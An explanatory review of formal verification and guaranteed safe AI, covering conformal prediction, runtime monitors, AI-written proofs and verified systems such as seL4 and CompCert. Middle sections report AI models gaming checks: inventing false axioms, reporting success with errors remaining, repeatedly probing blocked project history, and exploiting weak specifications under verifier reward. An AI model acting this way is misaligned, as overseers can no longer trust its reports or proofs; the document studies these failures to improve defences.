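The researchers proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, if its heading is reasonably close to straight. The proof covers the whole journey, not just a single image. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the edge and pointed outwards. When it started within 10 degrees of straight ahead, the region it could be in shrank to a small area near the centre within 16 seconds.

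The proof holds only for pictures that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications that made the proof feasible, including shrinking colour pictures from 200 × 360 pixels to 8 × 16 in greyscale and replacing the original generator with a smaller imitation.

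To check the generator, Katz and colleagues measured how far each training picture was from the closest picture the generator could produce. This exposed the flaw in a rejected version, which produced only the gaps between the painted dashes. But the check compares the generator with its own training data, which is the circularity Wing warned about. If those data contain no shadows, a generator that never produces shadows can still get a perfect score.

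### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to bound the next one. Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers record 99 predictions, measure how far each one missed, and sort the misses by size. If the next miss comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded miss. If that miss was 0.8 m, the pedestrian has a 90% chance of being within 0.8 m of the predicted position, and a car can avoid that area.

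The predictor can be a network of any size, and nobody has to understand it. The main assumption is that the old and new errors are exchangeable, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as having the same joint distribution in any order. The 90% is an average, so if a tenth of journeys are in the rain, the circle could contain the pedestrian 98% of the time on dry journeys and only 18% on wet ones.

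Robust versions allow for a limited change in conditions. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested one on simulated drones, with an allowed failure rate of 20%. They measured the change by total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old conditions and the new. If that distance is 0.172, a bound that covers 97.2% of errors under the old conditions still covers at least 80% under the new ones. With 500 recorded errors, the bound is the 487th smallest instead of the 401st.

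The correction kept coverage above 80%. But the distance of 0.172 came from reducing the drones' target speed from 6 to 5.9, a change of less than 2%. The method gives an infinite bound at a distance of 0.2, so this change reached 86% of the limit. Zhao and colleagues also estimated the distance from flights made after the change, which an operator entering new conditions would not have.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) got around part of this problem by generating new calibration data. A simulated car shares a two-lane corridor with two other vehicles and briefly measures how fast they drift sideways. A generative model then produces typical prediction errors for that rate of drift, and a robust correction allows for the generator's inaccuracy.

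They tested this in ten environments with progressively larger changes, including five environments the generator had not seen in training. The method met its 90% target in all ten, with almost no collisions. A car with fixed calibration data was often unsafe if it planned its route once at the start. Replanning along the way prevented many of the collisions, even where the prediction bounds had failed.

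This is the best evidence here that a guarantee can hold when conditions change. But the designers had anticipated the change, the car could measure it, and most of the unseen environments lay between ones the generator had trained on. Speed could also be a problem, because generating enough data could take up to half a second per decision, while the simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second.

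Rahaman and colleagues left out changes that the car itself causes, such as other drivers' reactions to it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains that such changes matter even without other drivers. A new control policy takes the system into different situations, so a bound is valid only for the policy under which it was calibrated. The paper proposes adding a margin for how much a policy change can alter the errors, but this requires a known limit on that effect.

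Another approach, adaptive conformal prediction, widens or narrows the bound in response to new errors. Its guarantee holds only on average over time, so the bound can fail at a critical moment. In *CoCoNav*'s (2026) crowd-navigation tests, it repeatedly produced infinite bounds after conditions changed, while two other conformal methods got the robot through a crowd of eight pedestrians every time.

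*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) extends the bounds for learned models of motion to unfamiliar states by assuming that errors change gradually from one state to the next. This assumption may be reasonable for a drone in open air, but a car can brake very differently if the road turns from dry to wet within a metre.

Engineers can avoid these assumptions by testing the finished controller where it will operate. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this with randomly sampled starting states. The statistics are sound, but proofs were supposed to improve on this kind of testing.

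### What a runtime monitor can recover

A monitor may detect in time that the model has stopped fitting. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitors that check operating conditions, monitors that reject inputs unlike the training data, and monitors that look for odd behaviour inside the network or in its outputs. For TaxiNet, a light sensor could detect darkness, and a comparison with the training pictures might detect the shadow.

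Păsăreanu and colleagues built a monitor that looks for patterns in the network's neuron activity that tend to accompany large errors. When it finds one, it rejects the picture and the system takes another. After too many rejections in a row, the system aborts. The monitor accepted 82.1% of the pictures. The team's counts imply that it accepted 66% of those in which TaxiNet got the heading wrong and 89% of those in which it got the heading right.

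Their calculation also gives every new picture the same chance of rejection, whatever happened to the last one. On that assumption, the system would reject all ten pictures it is allowed only about once in 30 million times. On a real runway, the next picture would probably contain the same shadow, so the monitor could reject many pictures in a row or miss the same error many times.

A monitor in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) did better at avoiding false alarms. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to reconstruct it. Autoencoders reconstruct unfamiliar pictures poorly, so when the reconstruction is bad enough, the aircraft brakes to a stop. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 simulated taxiing runs and tested it on 900 more. In over 80% of the runs where the monitor stopped the aircraft, the aircraft would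 otherwise have failed, though this figure doesn't measure how many dangers the monitor missed.

Even a correct alarm can come too late. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 5 m/s, as in the study by Katz and colleagues, and a misread image turns it 30 degrees off the line. It then moves sideways at 2.5 m/s. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it travels 6.25 m before it stops, including about 3.1 m sideways. The alarm must therefore come while the aircraft is still more than 3.1 m from the edge, and each second of delay brings the aircraft 2.5 m closer to it.

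A planner can keep enough room for this if it knows the longest possible delay, but not when the first sign of a mismatch is the accident itself. If the network misses a parked vehicle in an otherwise normal picture, the monitor may have nothing to detect before the collision. The wet road was similar, because the car's weak brakes became apparent only when it braked.

### Simulators written by language models

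Researchers can have a language model write a simulator instead of fitting a neural network to data. In WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented in 2024, a language model writes a Python program that calculates what each action will do and how much reward it will earn. The agent refines the program as it interacts with its environment (*Code World Model*, 2026) and can plan by running it, without calling the language model again (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a similar method, in which a search procedure picks the version of the program that best explains recorded events.

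The main advantage for safety is that people can read the result. If a line of the program sets the car's deceleration to 5 m/s², an engineer can see that it doesn't account for rain. A neural simulator could have the same flaw, but an engineer couldn't find it by looking at any single weight. Verifiers can also analyze the program directly.

A readable program can still be wrong, and testing it limits its likely error rate only in conditions like those in the test data. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 candidate programs, and one of them correctly predicts 10,000 new, independent steps. A program that is wrong once in 1,000 steps would pass that test only about once in 22,000 attempts. So even with 1,000 candidates, it is reasonable to conclude that the passing program's error rate is below 0.1% per step. But by the bound given earlier, a rate of 0.1% is still too high for a long run.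 The program that ignores rain will also pass if all the records come from dry roads.

Many of the examples in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this work, are games, websites and command-line tools, which a program can describe exactly because they are themselves software. No program exactly describes a physical environment such as a runway, so a safety proof would need a program that allows for a range of outcomes. Dickson doubted that AI would make modelling easy in time. AI has made simulators much easier to write, but checking them against the physical world still takes observations.

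### The Foundation World Models proposal

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes combining many of these ideas in one system. In its example, a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse would learn a world model as it works, and a verifier would check its plans against a formal specification throughout, not just at the end of training. The model would also track its own reliability in each part of the warehouse. If the robot found a shortcut that it had rarely used, the verifier would mark the route as uncertified even if the model predicted no danger, because the model could have missed a hazard such as forklifts.

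When the robot encountered something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a new world model as a program. A probabilistic model checker would check for violations of the specification, and the language model would revise the program in response. The robot would then test its plan and collect more data.

This is a research agenda with no experiments, published in a conference track for speculative ideas. It builds on earlier work that learned simplified world models and measured their error. These methods group similar situations and bound how far the simplified model's probabilities and rewards can differ from the real ones. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. The robot's shortcut violates both assumptions, and TaxiNet's results in the dark show how much a measured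 error can change.

Another foundation is safe policy improvement, in which a system adopts a new policy only if it would do better than the current one under every world model that fits the data. Delgrange says recent work has extended its theorems to deep learning but has not produced practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions. The proposal also leaves open how to verify programs fast enough when they keep changing.

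Delgrange suggests rewarding the language model when its programs pass verification. This could backfire, because the verifier compares a program with the specification, not with the warehouse. A program that left out the forklifts would pass more easily than an accurate one. New data could correct the omission, but perhaps only after the robot had encountered a forklift.

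## Benchmarks of AI-written proofs and verified code

Guaranteed safe AI would need far more proofs, specifications and models than people have ever written by hand. In published verification projects, proofs are often three to ten times as long as the code, and large projects can take years of expert work, according to Tan's master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which Max Tegmark supervised. The framework therefore depends on AI to greatly reduce this labor.

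In 2024 Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving, but he thought the hardest problems lay in modelling and specification. Experts had already spent decades on those problems, so he argued that AI systems as good as a human expert might not solve them. If solving them took a superintelligent AI, the help would come too late, because dangerous systems would already exist. In her reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann said that AI assistants able to draft parts of a formal model and suggest edits should arrive soon. She didn't want to automate modelling completely, because a mistaken or secretly hostile AI could then corrupt the model. People would still have to be able to check all of it.

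### How an untrusted AI can write a trusted proof

In a typical test, a person supplies a specification and leaves holes for the program and its proof. For example, the specification for a program that adds two binary numbers, stored as lists of digits, requires the answer to contain only 0s and 1s and to equal the sum of the inputs. A language model fills the holes and a proof checker examines the result, so nobody has to trust the model. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

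This works only if the model cannot change the statement or switch off the checker. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and other languages have similar placeholders. A model could also replace the specification with "true", which every program satisfies. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) therefore scanned each answer for such tricks as well as running the checker. They also worried that a model might open a comment in one blank it had to fill in and close it in another, so that the checker would ignore the specification in between, but no model did.

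### The 2025 vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues built a benchmark for vericoding, in which an AI system writes a program together with its proof. It contains 12,504 specifications in Lean, Dafny and Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. They ran nine off-the-shelf models on a little over 2,000 tasks in each language, usually with five attempts per task.

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
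|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The paper's headline figures are the ones in the middle column, which are higher than anyone using a single model would get.

Dafny and Verus leave much of the routine logic to an SMT solver, while a Lean proof must spell out more steps. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms in the same three languages, calls the difficulty with Dafny and Verus a "syntax barrier" and that with Lean a "search barrier". Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics and seen few programs in it. The models wrote programs easily but struggled to prove them correct. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines, and the models failed more often when their solutions were long.

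Bursuc and colleagues also reported that success on an older set of 782 Dafny tasks had risen from 68% to 96% in just over a year. Those tasks are easier because the model is given a finished program and has to write only the proof. The rise also overstates the progress of individual models, since the 68% came from one model and the 96% counts tasks solved by at least one of several. The best single model in 2025 solved 89%, which still cut the failure rate from 32% to 11%.

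### From exercises to a whole library

By May 2026 these scores were out of date. In Tan's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 117 of 187 Lean tasks (63%) from the VERINA collection, using error messages to repair its failed attempts. The best model in the 2025 benchmark had solved 15% of almost the same collection. The two set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough, but that seems unlikely to explain a fourfold increase.

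Short exercises are a poor guide to real software, where one proof can depend on definitions and lemmas in many other files. Tan built a harder benchmark from curve25519-dalek, a Rust library of elliptic-curve cryptography that the messaging app Signal uses. Each task is to prove in Lean that one function is correct, usually along with some helper statements. The median task has 10 helper statements and the largest has 179. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 3 of 30 tasks, or 5 when it could also use Lean tools. A more elaborate system that splits problems into smaller ones had done well on short exercises but solved only 2 of the 30 in a run that was unfinished when Tan reported it.

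Three months later, an AI system wrote a complete set of correctness proofs for the same library in 11.4 hours, for $467. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, used Verus instead of Lean and a newer model, Claude Fable 5, so the result is not directly comparable with Tan's. Clark Barrett, one of the verification researchers behind the 2024 position paper, is a co-author. People supplied the specifications of the library's public functions, a trusted collection of mathematical facts and the order in which to work through the modules. The AI wrote the specifications of the internal functions and all the proofs that connect them. Verus then checked 2,031 items and found no errors. The AI's proofs were about half as long as the earlier human-written ones.

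The earlier proof had taken three people five months. Sun and colleagues warn that this is not directly comparable with 11.4 hours, because the five months are calendar time and people had prepared a good deal before the AI started. They also tuned their system on this library, which they had chosen partly because it had a human proof to compare against. But they then verified a second library, an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that had no earlier proof, in 15 minutes for $4.14, with the specification already written. Even allowing generously for preparation, proving this kind of code had come to take little time or money.

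AI systems can also write the code along with the proof. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes how parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, were verified in Lean. It also includes experiments in which AI agents worked on both new code and its proofs. The researchers do not claim the experimental code is ready for production.

All these examples are cryptography, which suits verification unusually well. The functions are small, published mathematics defines their correct behaviour, and a mistake can do enough harm to justify the effort. Sun and colleagues proved that the code computes the right values, but not that the cryptography is secure or that an attacker can't learn a key by timing the calculation.

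### When the AI invents its own axioms

An early version of the system built by Sun and colleagues reported completing 97.1% of the proofs for curve25519-dalek. An audit found that 11 of these proofs rested on axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the AI had made up. Ten of the 11 were false for some inputs. One amounted to claiming that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Five other proofs worked locally but broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

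The prompt prohibited adding axioms, but nothing enforced the rule. The software enforced only a ban on changing the specification under proof, which held through all 451 rounds of work. Sun and colleagues therefore added automatic checks that reject new axioms and proofs that break other parts of the library. The finished system also rejects any attempt to change the checking tools or copy the human proof from the project's history. Without these checks or the rest of the system, Claude Fable 5 stopped after seven hours and $1,117 and reported success with seven errors remaining. It had also tried 38 times to look through the project's history, which the researchers had blocked.

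In a fresh session, the model that invented the 11 axioms proved corrected versions of all of them for $45, so lack of ability was not the main problem. Sun and colleagues trace the fabrications to long sessions in which the model's own accumulated output degraded its work. This is more reassuring about cost than about safety, because the automatic checks cover only the forms of cheating that somebody has thought of. A system deliberately trying to pass off a false proof would look for others. The best protection is to keep the final check small and independent, so that it examines only the finished proof, the original specification and the list of permitted axioms.

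### Why mathematics is the easier case

AI has progressed even further in mathematics. When Ammann wrote her reply, the best success rate on miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Bursuc and colleagues note that a system called Seed-Prover had reached 99.6% by August 2025. It had also solved just over half of PutnamBench, a harder collection that includes university competition problems. Tan reports that Seed-Prover's successor solved nearly 88%.

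AI systems have also settled open research questions. Tan reports that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, formalised and proved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including numbers 728 and 1026, which people had failed to solve for decades. Aristotle's proofs are in Lean, so a computer can check them.

Open problems in mathematics, such as those Erdős posed, already have statements, so someone who wants to trust a formal proof mainly has to confirm that the theorem it proves matches the original question. Even this check can be slow. Tan mentions a project to formalise a theorem by Peter Scholze, in which a team of experts spent a month translating the statement of one intermediate result into Lean. Most software has no precise statement of what it should do, and every new program needs its own. AI systems also have far less verified code than formal mathematics to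 learn from.

A theorem in pure mathematics also doesn't have to describe anything physical, but a proof about a power grid is useful only if its equations accurately describe the grid.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand. In about 9% of them the specification was too weak, and in another 15% an AI had translated the specification badly from another language. So roughly a quarter of the sampled solutions were valid proofs of something other than the intended property.

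Training can make this problem worse. Tan trained a small model to write Dafny programs by rewarding it mainly when the verifier accepted them. Its average score on unseen tasks rose from 2% to 58%, but many of the answers Tan read satisfied their specifications by exploiting flaws in them. A task called "Cowbell Packing" required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned 0. In a task about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the model just called it.

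Tan then had another AI model rate the tasks and removed those with unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications, which left 1,149 of 2,334 Dafny tasks. On these, the small model's score peaked at 25% and fell to 10% by the end of training. A larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try again eventually solved 31%. Because the filter also removed easy tasks, the drop from 58% is not a clean measure of cheating, but the first score was clearly misleading about what the model had learned.

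Models find the task harder when they must also write the specification. Dougherty's newsletter, Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods? (2025), covers VerifyThisBench, a benchmark in which a model is given a description in ordinary language and must write the specification, the program and the proof. Models such as o3-mini passed less than 4% of the time, but they are now old, and newer ones probably do much better. Dougherty argued that someone should fund an organisation to work on finding out what people want and confirming that a specification captures it. Dougherty treats this as a separate problem from the gap between the specification and the world.

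### Asking the user

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that the user is the only final authority on whether a specification is right. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of the 2, or 1, 3, 4, which drops both. An AI could write a program for either reading and prove it correct, but the proof would not show which reading the user meant.

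Experts can miss errors too. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. It should also have required every shared element to appear in the result.

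Automatic tests can catch this kind of mistake before anyone writes the program. Lahiri first checks that the specification accepts a set of inputs with their correct outputs, then corrupts the outputs and counts how many the specification rejects. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3]. Four corrupted versions might be an empty list, [2], [2, 3, 4] and [2, 2, 3]. GPT-4's specification accepts the first two and rejects the last two, so it scores 50%. The corrected specification rejects all four. In a larger evaluation, such tests found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors.

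A system called TiCoder gets the correct outputs from the user by asking a few yes-or-no questions about cases where several AI-written programs disagree, such as whether the elements shared by the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should include 2 once or twice. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. That is a large benefit, though the study was small and used benchmark problems.

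The method works because a person can look at two short lists and see what the answer should be. Lahiri acknowledges that most results so far concern small, self-contained functions, and asks what a specification would mean for a machine-learning pipeline. The difficulty is worse for many of the proposed uses of guaranteed safe AI. People wanted proofs for these uses because nobody can tell whether a DNA sequence or a year of grid settings is safe by looking at it.

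### How the 2024 forecasts have held up

Dickson and Ammann both expected AI to become good at writing proofs, and it has. Omohundro predicted in a comment on Ammann's post that AI theorem proving would soon be powerful and widely available, and that also looks right. For a few hundred dollars, AI can now write proofs that recently took a small team months, at least for well-specified cryptographic code.

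Ammann has been largely right about specifications for software, since AI systems that are not superintelligent now write useful ones. During the curve25519-dalek run, the AI corrected one of its own internal specifications after a machine-checked counterexample showed that it was false. A bad internal specification could do little harm there, because the finished proof had to establish the public specifications. But Dickson's objection still has force for the public specifications. People wrote these for both libraries that Sun and colleagues verified, and the proofs could not show that they were adequate.

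Dickson has the stronger case on models of the physical world. Language models can write simulators, as WorldCoder does, so Ammann's modelling assistants exist in some form. But proving became easier because a checker can reject a bad attempt quickly, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and learn from each. There is no such checker for a world model, and it may take years to observe something that exposes a mistake in it.

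Whether the help came too late also depends on what AI attackers could do in the meantime. Tan reports that by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. The cheap proofs for curve25519-dalek followed in August. The defence for software therefore arrived at about the same time as the threat, but most of the world's code still has neither a proof nor a specification to prove it against. In biology, AI has not yet produced a world model that could support the guarantees Dickson doubted.

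## Verified systems in operation

Verified software has been in use for more than 15 years, long enough to see where it fails. The best-documented cases are an operating-system kernel, a compiler and several military vehicles. None of them is an AI system, but their records show how well proven guarantees hold in ordinary use and against professional attackers.

### The seL4 microkernel

A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that needs full control of the hardware. It controls which parts of memory each program can use and which programs can send messages to each other, so it can stop an attacker who has taken over one program from reaching the rest.

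Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in the kernel. The original proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly code and the other 1,200 lines of C, which start the machine. The proof was 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 3,500 printed pages.

The main theorem is functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what its specification allows. This rules out common programming errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory. But a kernel could follow its specification and still let one program read another's secrets, if the specification allowed it. The team therefore also proved that the specification enforces isolation. A program can't change or learn from another program's data without permission, provided that whoever sets up the system grants the right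 permissions.

*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* states that the original proof assumed the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were correct. For some processors, the seL4 team later removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the compiled machine code behaves as the C code should.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. This is the developers' own count, and it excludes cases where the code correctly follows a bad specification. Unverified versions of the same kernel have fewer defects than ordinary software, but the team has found some, for example in the multicore version, so good programmers alone can't explain the verified code's record. Even in verified versions, the team has found small defects in the start-up code and in the assumptions about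 compilers and hardware.

### HACMS and the professional attackers

HACMS, the DARPA programme that Kathleen Fisher led before she joined ARIA, tested this kind of isolation against people trying to break it. Under the rules described in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the attackers had the source code, all the design documents and six weeks for each round, but no physical access to the vehicle. The tests assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

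The attackers connected to the original small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. The original version of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots, lasted less than an hour against the attackers, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018).

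The researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. Much of it was in Ivory, a new language that prevents memory errors. They also proved that the quadcopter would drop any command that lacked proper authentication. After another six weeks, the attackers had not found a way in.

The next round of attacks was harder to defend against. The researchers put seL4 on the communications computer and divided its software into two partitions, one with the code for talking to the ground station and the other with ordinary Linux and a camera application. They gave the attackers full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. The attackers destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying but couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight.

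In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and an infected USB stick attacked its main computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight. The safety pilot never touched the controls. Boeing's engineers had done most of the rebuilding, which suggests that people outside verification research can use verified components.

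The test with administrator rights is the strongest evidence, because it attacked the property that the seL4 team had proved. The before-and-after comparison is weaker because the original quadcopter had no security at all. Encryption and a careful rewrite would have helped even without proofs, and none of these accounts describes an equally careful unverified version for comparison. Much of the final software also had no full proof. Ivory prevents crashes and memory errors but doesn't ensure that a program behaves as intended. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system without a formal proof and relied on the seL4 computer to shield it from the outside world.

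### What the attackers still found

DARPA's *HACMS* states that the helicopter has "yet to be successfully hacked". The attackers' final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the researchers with an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but also lists weaknesses that remained in the final vehicles. Both accounts may be true, because Draper Laboratory doesn't say which aircraft had which weakness.

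Some specifications did not match what people wanted. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in. The attackers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers, as in the braking car example, had used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down.

Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which the programme had ruled out of scope early on. The tools also had problems, because non-experts could misunderstand what a tool had verified and overestimate their protection.

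Cofer and colleagues quote the attackers' conclusion that the final verified components had no memory corruption, faulty arithmetic operations or breaches of isolation. So the proofs seem to have eliminated the kinds of errors they covered, but an attacker could still exploit a bad specification or an unprotected radio link.

### CompCert and 325 compiler bugs

A compiler translates a program into machine code, and an error in the compiler can break a program that was correct as written. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code behaves as the original program should. It gave researchers an unusual chance to run the same test on verified and unverified software.

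In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program has only one correct result under the rules of the language. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If the versions from two compilers printed 7 and the version from a third printed 8, the third compiler was probably wrong.

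"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

CompCert had bugs too. Six were in the front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not cover. One of these made the compiler treat −1 as a very large positive number, so a comparison that should have been true came out false. Two more came from the model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out the limit on a number that one instruction stores in 16 bits, which can be no lower than −32,768, so CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so the mistake did not lead to a faulty program.

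Yang and colleagues spent six years of processor time looking for wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified middle section, which optimizes the code, and found none. They had found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. Their test generator, Csmith, did not produce programs with floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so the test covered only part of the language. This is still probably the cleanest evidence that verification works in practice, because outsiders ran the test, they had ordinary compilers for comparison, and the wrong-code bugs they did find in CompCert were outside what its developer had proved.

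CompCert's developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. Later tests found that the verified back end sometimes stopped with an internal error after the team added a new type of integer, as a CompCert developer described in a comment on Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify*. This is consistent with the proof, which guarantees that any machine code CompCert produces is correct, but not that it will always produce some. Stopping is only a nuisance in a compiler, but it could be fatal in a controller that has to keep an aircraft in the air.

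### Unsafe advice from ACAS X

With ACAS X, verification found problems in a design that already existed. The system warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them, for example, to climb or descend. It takes its advice from an enormous table that its designers computed by optimisation, so there is no simple rule that an engineer could read to see why the advice is safe. (The ACAS Xu networks that Reluplex checked were a compact replacement for a table of this kind.)

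Platzer's group used KeYmaera to prove when a given piece of advice is safe, assuming that the pilot obeys after a limited delay and the other aircraft holds its course. Suppose two aircraft flying level at the same height will meet in 20 seconds and must pass at least 100 feet apart. The system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). If the pilot takes five seconds to respond and the aircraft then climbs at the full rate, it gains 375 feet before the two pass, which is enough. With eight seconds' warning it gains only 75 feet, so the same advice is unsafe.

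The group then compared conditions like these with the advice in a development version of ACAS X and found situations in which the advice was unsafe. Some of these may have been harmless in practice, because ACAS X can change its advice a moment later. Finding them still allowed the designers to investigate before airlines relied on the system. But the proof doesn't cover what happens if the other aircraft turns.

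### The Perseverance landing

Dickson's example of the Perseverance lander supports his point more strongly than he suggested, because the formal check covered much less than the lander's software.

His source is *Formal Verification Ensures The Perseverance Rover Lands Safely On Mars*, an article by Hupcey and Campbell about Siemens's verification tools. Despite its title, the article describes checks on the design of one chip. The chip processed images for a navigation system that compared photographs of the ground with a stored map. Different parts of the chip ran on different clocks, so a signal passing from one part to another could arrive at the wrong moment and leave an unpredictable value. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Siemens's tools to look for such faults, and used one called PropCheck alongside ordinary simulation to look for other design errors.

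The landing didn't strictly depend on that chip. According to slides from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (2021), the spacecraft could still land without the map-based navigation, though it would have lost its means of steering around known hazards.

Confidence in the navigation system came mainly from testing. NASA's *The Perseverance of Testing* describes laboratory tests of the hardware, simulations of different conditions on Mars, and flights on helicopters and a rocket over the Californian desert. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) reports that the rover then landed five metres from its target, against a requirement of 60 metres.

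The engineers had also predicted the error. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* (Chen, Casoliva and colleagues, 2021) gives their best estimate before the landing as 33 metres. They added up the errors expected from the map, the sensors and the steering, each estimated from analysis, simulation and hardware tests. This numerical prediction of a physical outcome is closer to what guaranteed safe AI requires than anything PropCheck provided. The landing shows that engineers can make useful predictions of this kind without a formal proof, though one landing isn't enough to establish how reliable such predictions are.

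### Hardware faults and timing leaks

Proofs about software usually assume that memory keeps whatever the processor writes to it. Rowhammer breaks that assumption. If a program reads the same row of a memory chip enough times in quick succession, electrical interference can flip bits in neighbouring rows. If one of those bits records whether a program may write to a protected area, flipping it could give the program access that the kernel never granted, even though the kernel's code ran correctly. Better memory chips and error correction reduce this risk, but proving more about the kernel's code would not.

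Timing can also leak information between isolated programs, even if they never exchange messages or share memory. Two programs on the same processor often share a cache, a small store of recently used data. If the first program uses different parts of the cache depending on a secret key, the second can measure which of its own data has become slower to read and infer something about the key. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* states that seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels and that they need other defences.

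An attacker who can't break a verified component will presumably look for side channels like these, as Dougherty expected of a superintelligent system.

AI-written proofs have added a newer kind of weakness, which lies in the proofs' assumptions. In 2026, for example, an AI system invented axioms for curve25519-dalek.

### What the proofs cost

Fisher and colleagues collected figures on the effort behind several verified systems, some of which are in the table.

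| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 including proof | – | 3 |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 including proof | – | under 5 |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
| RockSalt browser sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | under 2 |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 including proof | – | 0.5 |

The figure for seL4 covers two person-years to design and write the kernel and 11 to prove it correct. The team spent another nine improving its tools. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why CompCert took so much less work. A compiler's correct behaviour is easy to state, because the compiled program has to behave as the source code specifies, while a kernel needs its own long specification. A compiler also works in separate stages, which its developer can prove correct one at a time, but the parts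 of a microkernel depend heavily on each other.

Verified software is also often a little slower. A standard message between programs took 227 processor cycles on seL4 and 206 on a comparable unverified kernel. Programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC at a common optimisation setting. These slowdowns seem small for an aircraft.

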